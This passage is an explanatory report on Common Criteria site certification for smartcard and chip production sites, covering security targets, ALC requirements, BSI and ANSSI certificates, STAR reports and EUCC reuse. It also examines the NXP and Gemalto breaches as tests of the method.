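Sii's *Site Security Target Lite* (2023) shows how one operator used these samples. It is the public version of the SST for a software office in Gdańsk, Poland, where Sii develops and tests smartcard software for the Dutch chip maker NXP. It describes the hacker in nearly the same words as the guidance, as someone with substantial expertise and standard equipment who may be working for pay. It replaces the guidance's cleaner with a burglar who may dress as a cleaner. Sii also adds unauthorised staff, a professional thief with specialised tools, an attacker who bribes or blackmails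 an employee, and someone who intercepts a shipment.

Operators probably copy from the guidance and from each other because they have no official template. A chip maker can start its security target from a protection profile, but there are no protection profiles for sites.

The evaluator doesn't check how the operator arrived at its list of threats. The guidance calls the list "axiomatic", so an SST can be consistent and still leave out an awkward threat. In Sii's SST, for example, the attacker wins over one employee, and none of the six threats involves two authorised employees working together. An SST may contain no threats at all, as long as it has policies, which are rules set by the operator or a government, such as an instruction that a defence ministry's suppliers follow the ministry's development guidelines. The main limit on the operator's freedom is the attack potential it claims,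 because the evaluator later has to judge the site's defences against an attacker of that strength. The MSSR controls also apply whichever threats are listed.

The next parts of the SST must give each threat an objective that counters it, and each objective a requirement that achieves it. For the paid hacker, the objective might be to keep design files on the network confidential, and the requirement would be ALC_DVS.2. The evaluator also checks for objectives that address no threat or policy and requirements that support no objective, both of which are defects.

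The operator must justify each connection, but the guidance allows justifications as short as a statement that a given objective directly counters a given threat, so a site can satisfy this part of AST with well-organized documents.

An operator may also write new requirements if they relate to the ALC class and no existing requirement already covers them. The operator must make them measurable and supply the steps for checking them, so that the result doesn't depend on the evaluator's opinion. According to the guidance, nobody can formally prove that a requirement is objective, and evaluators should use the existing ones as a model. But the existing requirements also leave room for judgment, since ALC_DVS asks for the measures that are "necessary".

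The site summary specification, which the guidance calls the most important part, tells other companies what the site needs from them and what it provides. A test house might state that wafers must arrive in sealed boxes with a list of contents, and that it returns them with a record of the chips that failed. The test house doesn't have to explain how it does the testing.

The evaluator checks that the parts of the SST are consistent with each other, but errors can remain in a public version. Sii mentions visitors to the 14th floor, although it occupies the 10th. More seriously, it states that the integrity of development tools isn't an asset, then a page later lists the tools as assets whose integrity it must protect. Sii surely meant the second statement, because someone who alters a compiler can plant a flaw in the finished software without touching the source code.

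### The minimum requirements

Every SST must claim at least ALC_DVS.1 for development security, ALC_CMC.3 for version control and ALC_CMS.1 for the list of items under that control.

Version 1.0 of the guidance is inconsistent about which ALC_CMS level the minimum includes. Its overview of the minimum gives ALC_CMS.3, its instructions for writing an SST give ALC_CMS.1, and its glossary omits the family. The criterion that evaluators use to pass or fail an SST also gives ALC_CMS.1, so that is the better reading of version 1.0. At ALC_CMS.3, the configuration list must also cover the product's parts and its source code or circuit layout.

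BSI now applies version 1.1, according to its page on site certification, so a new applicant should use the minimum in that version. The contradiction rarely matters in practice. The foundries in Dresden and Singapore, the Dresden mask shop and the office in Gdańsk all claim ALC_CMS.5, which exceeds both figures.

### Evaluating a site without a product

The ALC requirements are written as if there is always a product to examine. One of them, for instance, concerns the label that identifies the product's version. A new test house that has no customers yet has nothing to label. Under the guidance, the evaluator examines the process instead of its output, in this case by checking that the test house has a procedure for labelling products correctly.

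Other requirements change in the same way:

| Subject | In a product evaluation | In a site evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration plan | The plan for this product | An instruction that every project must have a plan |
| Configuration list | The items that make up this product | A procedure that fixes what every list must contain |
| Subcontractors | Who made which item | A procedure for recording who made which item |
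| Development tools | The settings used for this product | A procedure for recording the settings |

Evaluating procedures makes a certificate reusable, because a procedure can apply to products that nobody has designed yet. But it also weakens the evidence, because a written procedure only shows what people should do, and a company can write an excellent one and ignore it. The guidance partly deals with this by letting the evaluator look at earlier products from the same site. A foundry that has made chips for 20 years can show thousands of labels, but a new one has little to show besides its manuals.

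ALC_DVS changes less than the other families, because a wall or a firewall is there whether or not the site is working on a product. The difficulty is that ALC_DVS.2 requires the operator to justify its measures, and a site may handle harmless test chips one year and passport chips the next. The operator therefore has to justify each combination of measures it might use. For example, it could have one set of rules for ordinary wafers and a stricter set for wafers that already hold secret keys. A site that makes only one type of product can justify a single combination.

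### The visit and the report

The evaluator begins with the SST because it determines what else to examine. The evaluator then examines the site's documents, including its security rules, change procedures and descriptions of how goods move between buildings. The evaluator can't finish with the SST until the end because the SST must name the final version of every document used as evidence, and the site may still be correcting them.

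During the visit, evaluators gather some of their evidence by talking to staff. At a software office, they can ask programmers which coding rules apply to them, then check whether code from an earlier product follows those rules. It is a bad sign if a programmer has never heard of the rules, even if the manual is well written.

Germany has standard forms for much of this. BSI's rules for evaluators, the *Notes on Application and Interpretation (AIS)*, include report templates for the SST and for the ALC requirements. They also include a checklist for site visits, but BSI lists it with version 0.96 of the MSSR, which is far older than version 3.1.

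The evaluator records the results in an evaluation technical report for the certification body. Some evaluators also write a site technical audit report (STAR), which later product evaluations can reuse. If the certification body accepts the results, it writes a certification report and issues the certificate.

### The foundry in Dresden

BSI (2024) certified GlobalFoundries Fab 1 in Dresden on 7 March 2024 under version 3.1 of the Common Criteria. For the current certificate, BSI (2026) used the 2022 edition and added procedures from the EUCC, the European Union's scheme. Both certificates list the same six requirements:

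| Requirement | Level | What it means for a foundry |
|---|---|---|
| ALC_CMC.5 | Highest of five | It identifies every version of what it handles and controls each change |
| ALC_CMS.5 | Highest of five | Its list of tracked items extends to security flaws and development tools |
| ALC_DVS.2 | Higher of two | It protects designs and wafers, and justifies why the protection is enough |
| ALC_LCD.1 | Lower of two | It describes the phases of its work, but needn't measure them |
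| ALC_DEL.1 | Only level | It has secure procedures for delivery |
| ALC_TAT.3 | Highest of three | It documents its tools and technical rules, including those for subcontractors |

According to the guidance, only sites that deliver to users should claim ALC_DEL, the code for delivery, because others will fail it. It is a little puzzling, then, that the code is held by a foundry, whose wafers usually go to a test house or an assembly plant, and by the failure-analysis laboratory in Munich, which makes no products. A footnote on the Dresden certificate refers readers to the certification report for how each requirement applies to the site, so the six codes only indicate what the evaluator examined.

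The certificate also doesn't show the attack potential, which is in the SST. Two foundries with identical codes could therefore have claimed to withstand attackers of different strength.

BSI confirms that an approved evaluator followed the rules of the scheme and that the evaluator's conclusions are consistent with the evidence. The certificate applies only to this site and is subject to the terms of the certification report and the SST. It is "not an endorsement of the site", and BSI gives no warranty, express or implied. If a thief stole a customer's chip layout from the foundry, the customer could hardly claim that BSI had broken a guarantee.

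In a press release, GlobalFoundries (2020) said that BSI's president and a minister from the state of Saxony had presented its first Dresden certificate at a virtual ceremony. The head of the factory said BSI had attested that "all our systems and processes" met the highest standards. The later certificates support a narrower statement, since they cover only one stage of production and one of the six requirements is at the lower of its two levels.

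Cost figures are rare, but according to the same press release, GlobalFoundries spent a "single-digit million Euro amount" over two years to upgrade the site's security and IT systems. That is at most about €3,100 for each of its roughly 3,200 employees, and less than 0.1% of the more than $12 billion invested in GlobalFoundries' Dresden operations by then. These figures understate what certification could cost elsewhere, because a chip factory already has fences, guards and controlled access for commercial reasons. The amount covers upgrades and may not include the evaluator's fees or staff time.

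### How long a certificate lasts

Site certificates last for about two years, but five examples show how much that can vary:

| Site | Issued | Valid until | Whole months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, Singapore | 8 September 2023 | 9 February 2026 | 29 |
| Mask shop, Dresden | 16 November 2023 | 1 August 2025 | 20 |
| GlobalFoundries, Dresden | 7 March 2024 | 15 May 2026 | 26 |
| Failure-analysis laboratory, Munich | 7 August 2024 | 21 October 2026 | 26 |
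| GlobalFoundries, Singapore, with Fab7H added | 3 December 2024 | 9 February 2026 | 14 |

BSI (2024) gives the dates for the Munich laboratory. The two Singapore certificates explain some of the variation. When GlobalFoundries added a factory called Fab7H to the site, BSI issued a new certificate but kept the expiry date that BSI (2023) had set nearly 15 months earlier, probably because the new certificate relied partly on the old audit. The guidance permits this reuse when an operator extends a certificate.

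Dresden's current certificate expires on 2 June 2028, but the copy that GlobalFoundries published has no issue date. If the certificate is valid for exactly two years, it began 18 days after the previous one expired. If it is valid for 26 months, like the previous one, it began around the start of April 2026 and the two overlapped. An evaluator who needed to know whether the site had a valid certificate in late May 2026 would have to ask for the issue date.

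The certification body can maintain the existing certificate after a minor change at the site, such as a new model of camera, but a major change, such as moving the server room, requires a new certification. Once a certificate has expired, the site needs a re-evaluation even if nothing there has changed. The guidance also encourages operators to audit their own security measures between evaluations and adapt them to new circumstances. This is sensible because a lot can go wrong at a site in 26 months, and the certificate won't reflect a decline that nobody reports.

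### One floor in Gdańsk

For its Gdańsk office, Sii claims five of the Dresden foundry's six requirements, at the same levels, and leaves out delivery. The two sites otherwise have little in common. The foundry has more than 50,000 square metres of clean room, while Sii's site consists of seven project rooms and a server room on the 10th floor of Olivia Prime, a building in a business park.

Employees enter through a turnstile at the welcome desk, and their badges give them lift access only to the 10th floor. They need the badge again to enter each project room. Cameras record the rooms day and night, and Sii keeps the recordings for 90 days. Cleaners work under supervision during working hours, which makes it harder for a cleaner to steal documents, one of the sample threats in the guidance.

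Sharing a building complicates the response to a burglary. The guards work for the building's administrator and have no access to Sii's rooms. If something happens at night, they call Sii's emergency contact. An evaluator who applies the timing rule for walls and guards would have to consider whether the reaction time includes that person's journey. Sii can't avoid the issue by relying on logins as its stop layer, because it also keeps chips, development boards and printed documents on the premises.

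The office also depends on its customer, NXP, for much of its IT security, including network equipment, tools and the version-tracking system, so the SST covers only work for NXP. If Sii took on a second chip maker, that work would fall outside the evaluated scope, even if the same programmers did it in the same rooms. GlobalFoundries says NXP was also a "key driver" of the certification in Dresden, though the foundry there sells its services to many companies.

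An office can move more easily than a foundry. Sii revised its SST in October 2017 for the Olivia Star building and again in February 2019 for Olivia Prime. Each move replaces most of the physical security that an evaluator has inspected, even if the staff, software and customer stay the same.

### What outsiders can read

BSI publishes a list of certified sites. Each entry gives the operator, the evaluator, the type of site, the requirements and the dates. It usually also has a short description of the boundary and links to the certification report and the SST. For example, the list gives TÜV Informationstechnik as the evaluator of the Singapore foundry and Deutsche Telekom Security as the evaluator of the Dresden mask shop.

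The more revealing documents stay private. The evaluation technical report goes to the certification body, and the site keeps its detailed security procedures. The operator can leave sensitive details out of the SST. Under ALC_DVS, for instance, the site summary must cover how goods are protected on their way in and out, but it can omit security inside the building. Sii's public version describes the route from the front door to the project rooms in some detail, but the floor plan is available only at the office during an evaluation.

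This secrecy is justified, because a report on a site's weak points would help an intruder. But it also prevents outsiders from judging how thorough the evaluator was. BSI lists only the sites that passed, so readers can't tell which sites failed, how many clients an evaluator turned away, or whether an operator redrew its site's boundary in order to pass.

### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator has a conflict of interest because the company it inspects is also its customer. A testing company known for failing sites may lose business to a more lenient one. The short life of certificates makes this worse, since each client needs a new contract about every two years.

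The usual reply is that the certification body supervises the evaluator. In a product report, BSI (2025) explains that a company it has recognised normally carries out the evaluation, or BSI does so itself. Recognition gives BSI some power over these companies, because it assesses them before admitting them, and one that loses recognition can no longer do this work in Germany. Standard templates and the MSSR also make it harder for an evaluator to apply a weaker standard unnoticed.

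Supervision is better at catching conclusions that contradict the evidence than at catching tests that were never done. Suppose an evaluator reports that a site's alarm meets the requirements, but the attached test results show that it didn't go off. A careful reader at BSI should notice that. But if the evaluator never tried the back door, the report may contain nothing that reveals the omission. BSI's statement on the Dresden certificate, that the conclusions are consistent with the evidence, would still be true in that case.

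The certification body may also depend on the applicant's money. A certification report from BSI (2026) lists a federal regulation on costs among the legal bases for BSI's work, so applicants presumably pay BSI too. This is a small concern for a public agency that charges official fees, but a larger one for a private body such as TrustCB, which licenses the evaluators for its own scheme and has to attract customers. Operators also have some choice of certification body. For example, Sii's office is in Poland, but its public SST is on the website of France's cybersecurity agency, and BSI certifies many factories in Asia.

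Customers provide another check. NXP pushed for certification in Dresden, and it would suffer if its designs leaked from the foundry. A chip maker in that position has reason to want a strict evaluator and enough buying power to insist on one. But its interests don't fully match the passport holder's, because it also wants the site certified in time to start production.

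## How does a site certificate count when a product is certified?

Even when every site has a certificate, a product's evaluator must still establish that the sites together meet the ALC requirements. The Common Criteria guidance splits this work into two procedures. In splicing, the manufacturer combines its sites, certified and uncertified, into one development environment, and the evaluator checks that they fit together. In integration, the evaluator counts the result towards the requirements in the product's security target.

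A product that comes from a single certified site needs no splicing. If the site's certificate is still valid and covers the whole life cycle, the evaluator has nothing more to do under ALC. Chips, however, rarely come from a single site.

### A chip from three sites

Suppose a company designs a passport chip in its own office. A fab makes the wafers, and a test house tests them, loads the first keys and ships the chips to the passport factory. All three sites have certificates. The company wants the chip certified at EAL5 with two additions, ALC_DVS.2 and AVA_VAN.5.

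It first works out which ALC requirements the chip has to meet, then compares them with the certificates. The certificates in this table are invented:

| Subject | Level the chip needs | Design office | Fab | Test house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version control (ALC_CMC) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Tracked items (ALC_CMS) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Site security (ALC_DVS) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tools (ALC_TAT) | 2 | 1 | 3 | None |
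| Life cycle (ALC_LCD) | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Delivery (ALC_DEL) | 1 | None | None | None |
| Attack potential | High | High | High | High |

The certificates cover the first three rows. The design office is one level short on tools because its evaluator checked the design software but not the rules engineers follow when using it. The test house has no entry for tools and doesn't need one, since only sites that develop or build the product have to claim ALC_TAT.

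Nobody has evaluated delivery. The test house never claimed ALC_DEL because it used to send wafers back to its customers, but it now ships finished chips to the passport factory. Nobody has evaluated the whole life cycle from design to delivery either. Evaluators have checked only the office's and the fab's own phases.

The company can close the gap at its design office by having the certificate extended to ALC_TAT.2, with the earlier results still counting, or by having the design rules examined as part of this product's evaluation. The second option avoids the paperwork of a new certificate, but the evaluator of the company's next chip would have to examine the same rules again. The company has the same choice for delivery, but the test house holds that certificate and will probably want to extend it only if other customers also need chips shipped from there.

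A site with no certificate can take part too. If the company shipped its chips from an uncertified warehouse, for example, the evaluator would have to examine the warehouse's version control and security as well as its delivery procedures. The company could also apply for one certificate covering all its sites. That would suit a manufacturer that always uses the same sites, but not one that changes test houses often.

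The evaluator also checks that each certificate is still valid, and the more sites a product has, the more likely it is that a certificate will expire during the evaluation. If certificates last 24 months, their expiry dates are spread evenly, and a product evaluation takes six months, each certificate has a one in four chance of expiring during the evaluation. With three sites, the chance that at least one expires is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. With a dozen it is 97%, so a manufacturer with a long production chain will nearly always need at least one certificate renewed during an evaluation.

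Even valid site certificates can't cover every ALC requirement. Whether development tools give predictable results depends partly on the source code or circuit layout they produce, and a site evaluator may have no product to examine. The product's evaluator examines that material later and can fail the product because of it. That evaluator also checks every item on the product's configuration list, not just the procedure for compiling it.

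### Checking the joins

BSI calls splicing the "most crucial point" of site certification, because sites that are sound individually may give less assurance when combined. A site evaluator can't detect this, because the other sites are outside the boundary of the evaluation.

The evaluator tests the combination with ALC_LCD, the life-cycle requirement, which concerns the phases of work inside the site during a site evaluation and the interfaces between sites during splicing. The manufacturer supplies a life-cycle model showing what each site contributes, and the evaluator checks that the phases support each other and don't conflict. The evaluator can also compare the needs and outputs stated in each site's SST.

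In the invented example, the evaluator might find these problems:

| What moves | Sender's SST | Receiver's SST | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout file, from office to fab | The office encrypts the file | The fab accepts only files with a digital signature | Nobody signs the file |
| Wafers, from fab to test house | The fab expects the recipient to arrange secure transport | The test house expects the sender to arrange it | Nobody protects the wafers on the road |
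| Faulty chips, from test house to fab | The test house returns them | The fab takes nothing back | Nobody destroys them |

The fab and the test house could each have passed their own evaluation even though their transport rules don't fit together. The wafers would be easier to steal from an unguarded lorry between the sites than from either building.

The company can fix all this in its life-cycle model. It can tell the office to sign the file, hire a secure haulier, and pay the test house to shred faulty chips. If the test house has never shredded chips before, its certificate won't cover the shredding, so the evaluator will have to examine that too.

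This check relies heavily on documents, and an evaluator who reads three SSTs is mostly comparing written commitments. *Visite de l'environnement de développement* (2025), the site-visit rules of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, also requires the product's evaluator to make sure that the manufacturer actually develops the product under the audited procedures, in the premises and on the computer systems that the auditors saw, or in conditions at least as good.

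A fab's certificate can cover both ordinary and stricter rules. If someone books a company's order there as ordinary work, the chip won't get the stricter protection one might expect from the certificate.

### Why every site must match the chip

The evaluator also checks that the attack potential claimed in each SST is at least as high as the product's AVA_VAN level. If the test house in the example had claimed only moderate attack potential, the company couldn't have used the test house's certificate for a chip at AVA_VAN.5, even though the certificate would still have listed ALC_DVS.2.

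One reason is that a thief can choose which site to target. If the office and the fab can withstand a skilled team but the test house can't, the team will attack the test house. The other reason is that poor protection at any one site can lower the chip's own rating.

In an invented example, a chip passes only if every attack the evaluator finds scores at least 31 points. The easiest attack scores 33, including six points for obtaining the chip's layout. If even one site protects the layout poorly, the attack loses those six points and scores 27, so the chip fails.

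Under ANSSI's rules, a site must normally correct any failure to meet the criteria before it can pass. But if a correction would take too long or cost too much, and the failure affects only confidentiality, the manufacturer may instead accept zero points for knowledge of the product, which means evaluators rate attacks on the chip as if attackers already had the design. A chip with strong enough defences can still pass, such as one that scores 33 points from other factors alone.

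The French exception rightly doesn't extend to integrity. If someone at the site can alter the layout, the chips themselves may be faulty, and deducting points from an attack rating won't fix them.

Comparing levels site by site still does not account for the number of sites. Suppose every site meets the high level and has a 1% chance per year of leaking the design. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 3% with three sites and about 11% with twelve, but both chains would pass the comparison. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by sending each site only the files it needs, but the guidance has no calculation that would give it credit for this.

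### What a STAR adds

A site's certificate contains little of the detail that an evaluator needs for splicing. The site technical audit report (STAR) supplies much of that detail, and SOGIS's *Site Technical Audit Report template* (2018) gives a common format for the report. SOGIS, also written SOG-IS, is the agreement under which European certification bodies recognised each other's product certificates before the EUCC.

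In a STAR, the evaluator describes each service the site performs, the areas it uses, and everything that enters or leaves, such as files, masks and wafers. If the test house later moves its testing machines to another floor, the next evaluator can see that the earlier audit didn't cover that floor. The STAR also identifies the site's assets, the highest class of confidential information that the auditors considered, and any outside connections that a service depends on. It lists the verdict for each ALC family and the documents and tools that support it.

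The list of problems is probably the most useful part for a second evaluator. The first evaluator records whether each problem is open or closed and justifies any departure from the MSSR. A separate section lists checks that the next evaluator must make before reusing the audit. For example, the auditors of the test house might notice that one camera has a poor view of the loading bay. They could pass the site and leave an instruction to check that the camera has been moved.

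In French practice, a site must deal with any non-conformity, which is a failure to meet the criteria, before it can pass. Evaluators can also make a remark about something that is good enough but could be better, and this can stay open after the site passes. By the next visit, a remark may have become a non-conformity because attackers have improved.

The two documents differ in several ways:

| | Site certificate | STAR |
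|---|---|---|
| Author | Certification body | Evaluator |
| Readers | Usually anyone | Only people who need to know |
| Main content | The site's name, the requirements it met and an expiry date | Services, areas, goods in and out, problems and checks for the next evaluator |
| Origin | Site certification only | Site certification, product evaluation or a regular series of visits |

A site can therefore have a STAR without ever having been certified. A certified site should have one too, because the SOGIS template requires a STAR even after a site certification. The evaluator may then fill sections of it with references to the SST and the certification report to avoid repetition.

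The template restricts readers to the site's operator or sponsor, the testing companies and the certification bodies. A chip maker that hires the test house isn't included unless it also sponsored the audit. It might have to rely on its evaluator to learn whether the test house has open problems, even though its own design could leak.

A STAR also goes out of date. ANSSI generally lets evaluators reuse the results of a visit for one year, or for two and a half years if the auditors used the MSSR. Both periods run from the visit, not from the day a certificate is signed.

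If BSI counts in the same way, that would explain why its certificates last for odd periods. Counting back 30 months from the expiry dates of the certificates for the mask shop, the Dresden foundry and the Munich laboratory, and of the first Singapore certificate, puts the visits between one and ten months before BSI issued the certificates. The reports could plausibly have taken that long to finish, but BSI may use another method.

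### Who accepts whose audits

The member countries of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) recognise each other's product certificates within agreed limits. Evaluators must follow the arrangement's mandatory supporting documents, and all members recognise the certificates that result. Its other supporting documents are guidance, and cover matters where the members don't require mutual recognition. The 2007 document on site certification is guidance, so it doesn't require any country to accept a foreign site certificate.

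BSI takes the same position. The recognition arrangements don't automatically cover site certificates, but they support the reuse of a site's results in a product evaluation. The certification body responsible for the product decides each case. For instance, a Spanish body certifying a chip from a BSI-certified fab may accept the fab's results, ask for more evidence or send its own evaluator.

Certification bodies in Europe seem to accept STARs from other schemes more often than these rules require. According to TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?*, the Dutch, French, German and Spanish schemes have accepted each other's STARs for more than a decade. TrustCB describes this as an informal working-level agreement and says site certification was never formally part of the SOG-IS scheme.

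TrustCB has a commercial interest in this account, because it sells site certification to customers who want audits that count in several countries. Other evidence supports part of the account. The SOGIS template was meant to standardize how all the agreement's certification bodies report site audits, which suggests that they used each other's reports at least sometimes. According to TrustCB's *NSCIB Scheme Document*, the Dutch scheme made the Joint Interpretation Library's guides mandatory, so Dutch auditors worked from the same collection of requirements as their French and German colleagues.

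The national rules are less definite. BSI supports reuse but keeps the right to refuse. The chapter on reuse in ANSSI's rules for site visits sets time limits and checks but doesn't mention audits from other countries' schemes. Most likely, the four schemes accept each other's audits by custom, and a site's operator couldn't force any of them to continue.

France has two national procedures. ANSSI's *Certification critères communs de la sécurité offerte par les sites* (2025) describes site certification as a separate procedure from the one for products. ANSSI's *Mutualisation des composants d'assurance ALC* (2022) describes "generic evaluation", which pools ALC results between evaluations.

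A foreign evaluator may not find a French site certificate on any public list, because the applicant can ask ANSSI to keep it confidential. Anyone can check whether such a certificate is valid by emailing the applicant and copying ANSSI, which will confirm or correct the applicant's answer. Checking is sensible because ANSSI can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days or withdraw it if the site's operator fails to meet its obligations.

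### Sites under the European scheme

The EUCC applies to products, and TrustCB says that the EUCC regulation contains no explicit site certification. This fits ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme*, which lists hardware, software and components as what suppliers can certify. The scheme covers a factory only as part of a product's evaluation.

The EU has nevertheless given evaluators common tools for sites. On 8 December 2025, the European Commission adopted an amendment that brought in version 2 of the MSSR and version 1 of the STAR methodology. Both apply to smartcards and similar devices, and to hardware devices with security boxes. According to ENISA's *Star Methodology* (2025), the STAR is meant to support the reuse of ALC results between similar products, evaluators and certification bodies. ENISA recommends a template for it.

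Supporting reuse does not oblige a certification body to accept someone else's STAR. A French product certificate under the EUCC is valid across the EU, and the French evaluation behind it may rely on a German audit of a fab, but this does not give the audit itself EU-wide status. When the next manufacturer brings the same fab to a Spanish certification body, that body has to decide for itself whether to accept the German audit.

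National site certificates can continue alongside the EUCC. ANSSI issues them under a 2002 French decree that also governs how France applies the EUCC. BSI still certifies sites, including the Dresden foundry.

TrustCB, which ran certification under the Dutch national scheme (NSCIB), reports that the scheme has closed to new certifications and only maintains existing ones. TrustCB has launched a private site certification scheme based on the old Dutch rules for site audits, and wants other countries to accept its STARs as they accepted the Dutch ones.

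TrustCB's page about the new scheme states that following recognised methods "ensures" that public and private schemes will recognise its STARs as reusable, but its article on the EUCC gives less assurance. The article says that the old agreement "will continue" and offers as evidence that talks with the other schemes "have been positive". It also calls TrustCB's scheme "ready for recognition", which suggests that TrustCB was still waiting for some of that recognition when it published the article.

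The other bodies have good reasons to agree. TrustCB's auditors are experienced, the methods are now common across the EU, and refusing would mean repeating audits that manufacturers have already paid for. But accepting a private company's scheme is a bigger step than accepting another country's national scheme, and neither BSI's policy nor ENISA's description of the STAR requires anyone to accept it. A test house that wants a TrustCB audit to count towards a German product certificate would be wise to ask BSI before paying for the audit.

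## Have audited sites kept their secrets?

Four known cases can test the method: an intrusion at the chip maker NXP, the theft of SIM card keys from Gemalto, faulty key production for Estonian identity cards, and the leak of a new chip process from TSMC in Taiwan. NXP had certified sites during the intrusion, but it isn't clear from public accounts whether the intruders reached any of them. In the other three cases, it isn't established whether a site certificate covered the place involved, so none of the four is a proven failure of a certified site. They do show how secrets get out and whether a visiting auditor could have noticed.

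### Two years inside NXP

NXP makes chips for products including passports, bank cards and cars. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in November 2023 that a hacker group called Chimera had access to NXP's network from late 2017 until early 2020. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023), an entry in a list of cyber operations, names China as the suspected sponsor. It reports that the group monitored employees' communications and stole chip designs.

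The intruders logged in as NXP employees. According to NL Times' *Chinese spies had acces to Dutch chip maker NXP's systems*, they took account details from earlier leaks at services such as LinkedIn and Facebook, and tried many passwords until one worked. NXP used two-factor authentication, but Computable, a trade publication, reports that the group got in anyway and then searched protected servers for chip designs and trade secrets.

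Van Gerven writes in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years* that "large amounts" of sensitive data left the network, but it isn't publicly known which designs or software the data included. NXP acknowledged that it had lost intellectual property but said there was no material damage. It also mentioned the breach in several annual reports.

Investigators discovered the NXP breach while looking into another one. In autumn 2019 the Dutch airline Transavia noticed that someone had broken into its booking systems. The security company Fox-IT investigated and saw the hackers connecting to internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters. The same group attacked seven Taiwanese chip companies, according to IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant*.

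### The certificates NXP held

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certified several NXP sites just before and during the intrusion. One report covers offices in Munich (ANSSI, 2017), and another covers a chip factory in Austin, Texas (ANSSI, 2017). On 15 December 2017, around the time the intrusion began, the agency certified a development site near Glasgow, stating that it met every requirement of the MSSR (ANSSI, 2017). The edition in force there was version 1.1 from 2013, much older than the one described earlier.

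The Glasgow evaluator had delivered its report on 10 October, so its findings may have been correct when it wrote them. But ANSSI (2018) certified NXP's development site in San Jose, California, on 24 December 2018, when the intruders had been in the company's network for about a year. The first version of the site's public SST dates from August 2018, so the evaluator there probably did much of its work during the intrusion.

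That doesn't mean the evaluator missed something in San Jose. The site's staff work on computers that NXP runs elsewhere, which the SST does not cover. *Site Security Target Lite NXP San Jose* (Caffrey, 2018) assumes that the site's workstations, NXP's remote IT systems and the connection between them already satisfy all relevant ALC requirements.

At least some of NXP's servers were in a locked cage in a data centre at Norderstedt, near Hamburg. *Site Security Target Lite Akquinet Hamburg* (Bouly, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who designs a security chip from a desk in Glasgow while the data and the computing stay in the cage. NXP also relied on technical support from the IT company HCL, provided from a room in Gothenburg, Sweden. ANSSI (2018) certified that site at NXP's request. According to the site security target (HCL, 2017), the staff had root access, meaning full control,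 to the computers of the business units they supported. They could have opened or changed design files, although their job didn't require it.

Each of these three SSTs leaves part of the network to NXP:

| Site | What the SST covers | What it leaves to NXP |
|---|---|---|
| San Jose | Two floors of development offices | The workstations, the remote systems and the connection to them |
| Norderstedt | A cage of servers and the secured remote access to them | An encrypted connection to NXP's network |
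| Gothenburg | A support room whose staff have root access | An encrypted connection, with its equipment and keys |

The method allows this. Splicing lets a product's evaluator check whether one site provides what another assumes, and ANSSI tells users of the Glasgow certificate to make sure the SST's assumptions hold. But an encrypted connection only prevents eavesdropping, and if an intruder logs in as an employee, it encrypts the intruder's commands too.

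All three SSTs list a remote hacker with substantial expertise among their threats. The main defence in Gothenburg's SST is to keep the site's support computers up to date and connect them to NXP only through encryption equipment. This is a reasonable defence against someone who attacks the room from the internet, but it doesn't protect against someone who uses a password stolen from an employee at another NXP office.

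Strong authentication and a development network that other parts of the company can't reach should have stopped the intrusion, and log checks should at least have revealed it. A visiting auditor could have tested the login procedure, for example by asking how an employee who loses a phone gets a new second factor. The auditor would have been much less likely to notice the intruders, because they looked like employees in the logs. HCL promised security meetings at least every six months and an internal audit every year. A site that kept to this schedule would have held about four meetings and two audits while Chimera was in NXP's network.

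How badly the case reflects on site certification depends on which servers the group searched. NXP makes many chips that never go through a Common Criteria evaluation, and the stolen designs may all have come from those. In that case the group broke into the company but not into its certified areas. If the group used employees' accounts to reach the servers for passport chips, it defeated the protection that ANSSI had certified.

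NXP also held an ISO 27001 certificate, which it first obtained in May 2015. BSI Group, a British company unrelated to Germany's BSI, issued the *Certificate of Registration* (2024), which lists about 50 locations, including the Eindhoven headquarters. The list may have been different in 2017. If it already included Eindhoven, the intrusion reflects more directly on the ISO certificate than on any site certificate, since the known traces lead there.

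### SIM keys from Gemalto

Every SIM card contains a secret key, and the mobile operator has a copy. The phone and the network use the key to encrypt calls, so anyone else who has it can listen in without the operator's help. The card's manufacturer has to send the operator a file of keys for each batch, and a thief who can't get into the factory may be able to intercept that file.

In February 2015 the news site The Intercept reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that American and British intelligence had hacked Gemalto in 2010 and 2011. Gemalto was then the world's largest maker of SIM cards (Mok, 2015, *Gemalto hacking shows that NSA and GCHQ are not shy about targeting*). One slide from GCHQ, the British agency, describes malware on several of the company's machines. According to Softpedia, the agency believed it had compromised the whole network.

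Gemalto published its reply six days after the story. It had detected sophisticated attacks in 2010 and 2011, and it concluded that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened". But Gemalto said the attackers had breached only its office networks and couldn't have stolen keys on a massive scale. It found no breach in the systems that ran its SIM business or in the separate network for bank cards, identity cards and passports (Silicon Trust, 2015).

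Both accounts come from interested parties. An agency's internal slide may exaggerate a success, and a company with worried customers has a strong reason to play down a theft. Six days is also a short time to investigate events from four or five years earlier. If the attackers were careful, the traces may have been gone by then.

The operation aimed to intercept keys on their way between suppliers and operators. Gemalto (2015) says it had a secure transfer system in wide use by 2010, and admits that theft could have occurred, though only through "rare exceptions" to that system. This matters for audits because a single exception can expose millions of customers, for example if an operator orders five million cards and receives all the keys in one badly protected file.

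The company also argued that stolen keys would only have exposed calls on older 2G networks. But Android Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys* points out that 2G was still the norm in many of the countries the agencies were reportedly interested in, such as Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen.

The control that should have prevented the theft is the protection of sensitive material all the way to the customer. An auditor could have seen the failure of this control much more easily than the fault at NXP, because an exception to the transfer system is a standing arrangement with a particular operator and leaves records. The auditor could have asked for a list of customers, picked a few and checked how each received its last batch of keys.

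The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, runs a counterpart to site certification called the Security Accreditation Scheme, in which auditors inspect plants that make SIM cards. Gemalto supplied so many operators that some of its plants very likely took part. It is unclear which of them were accredited in 2010 and 2011, or whether the accreditation covered the exchange of keys with operators, so the theft can't be counted as a failure of that scheme either.

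### Estonian identity cards

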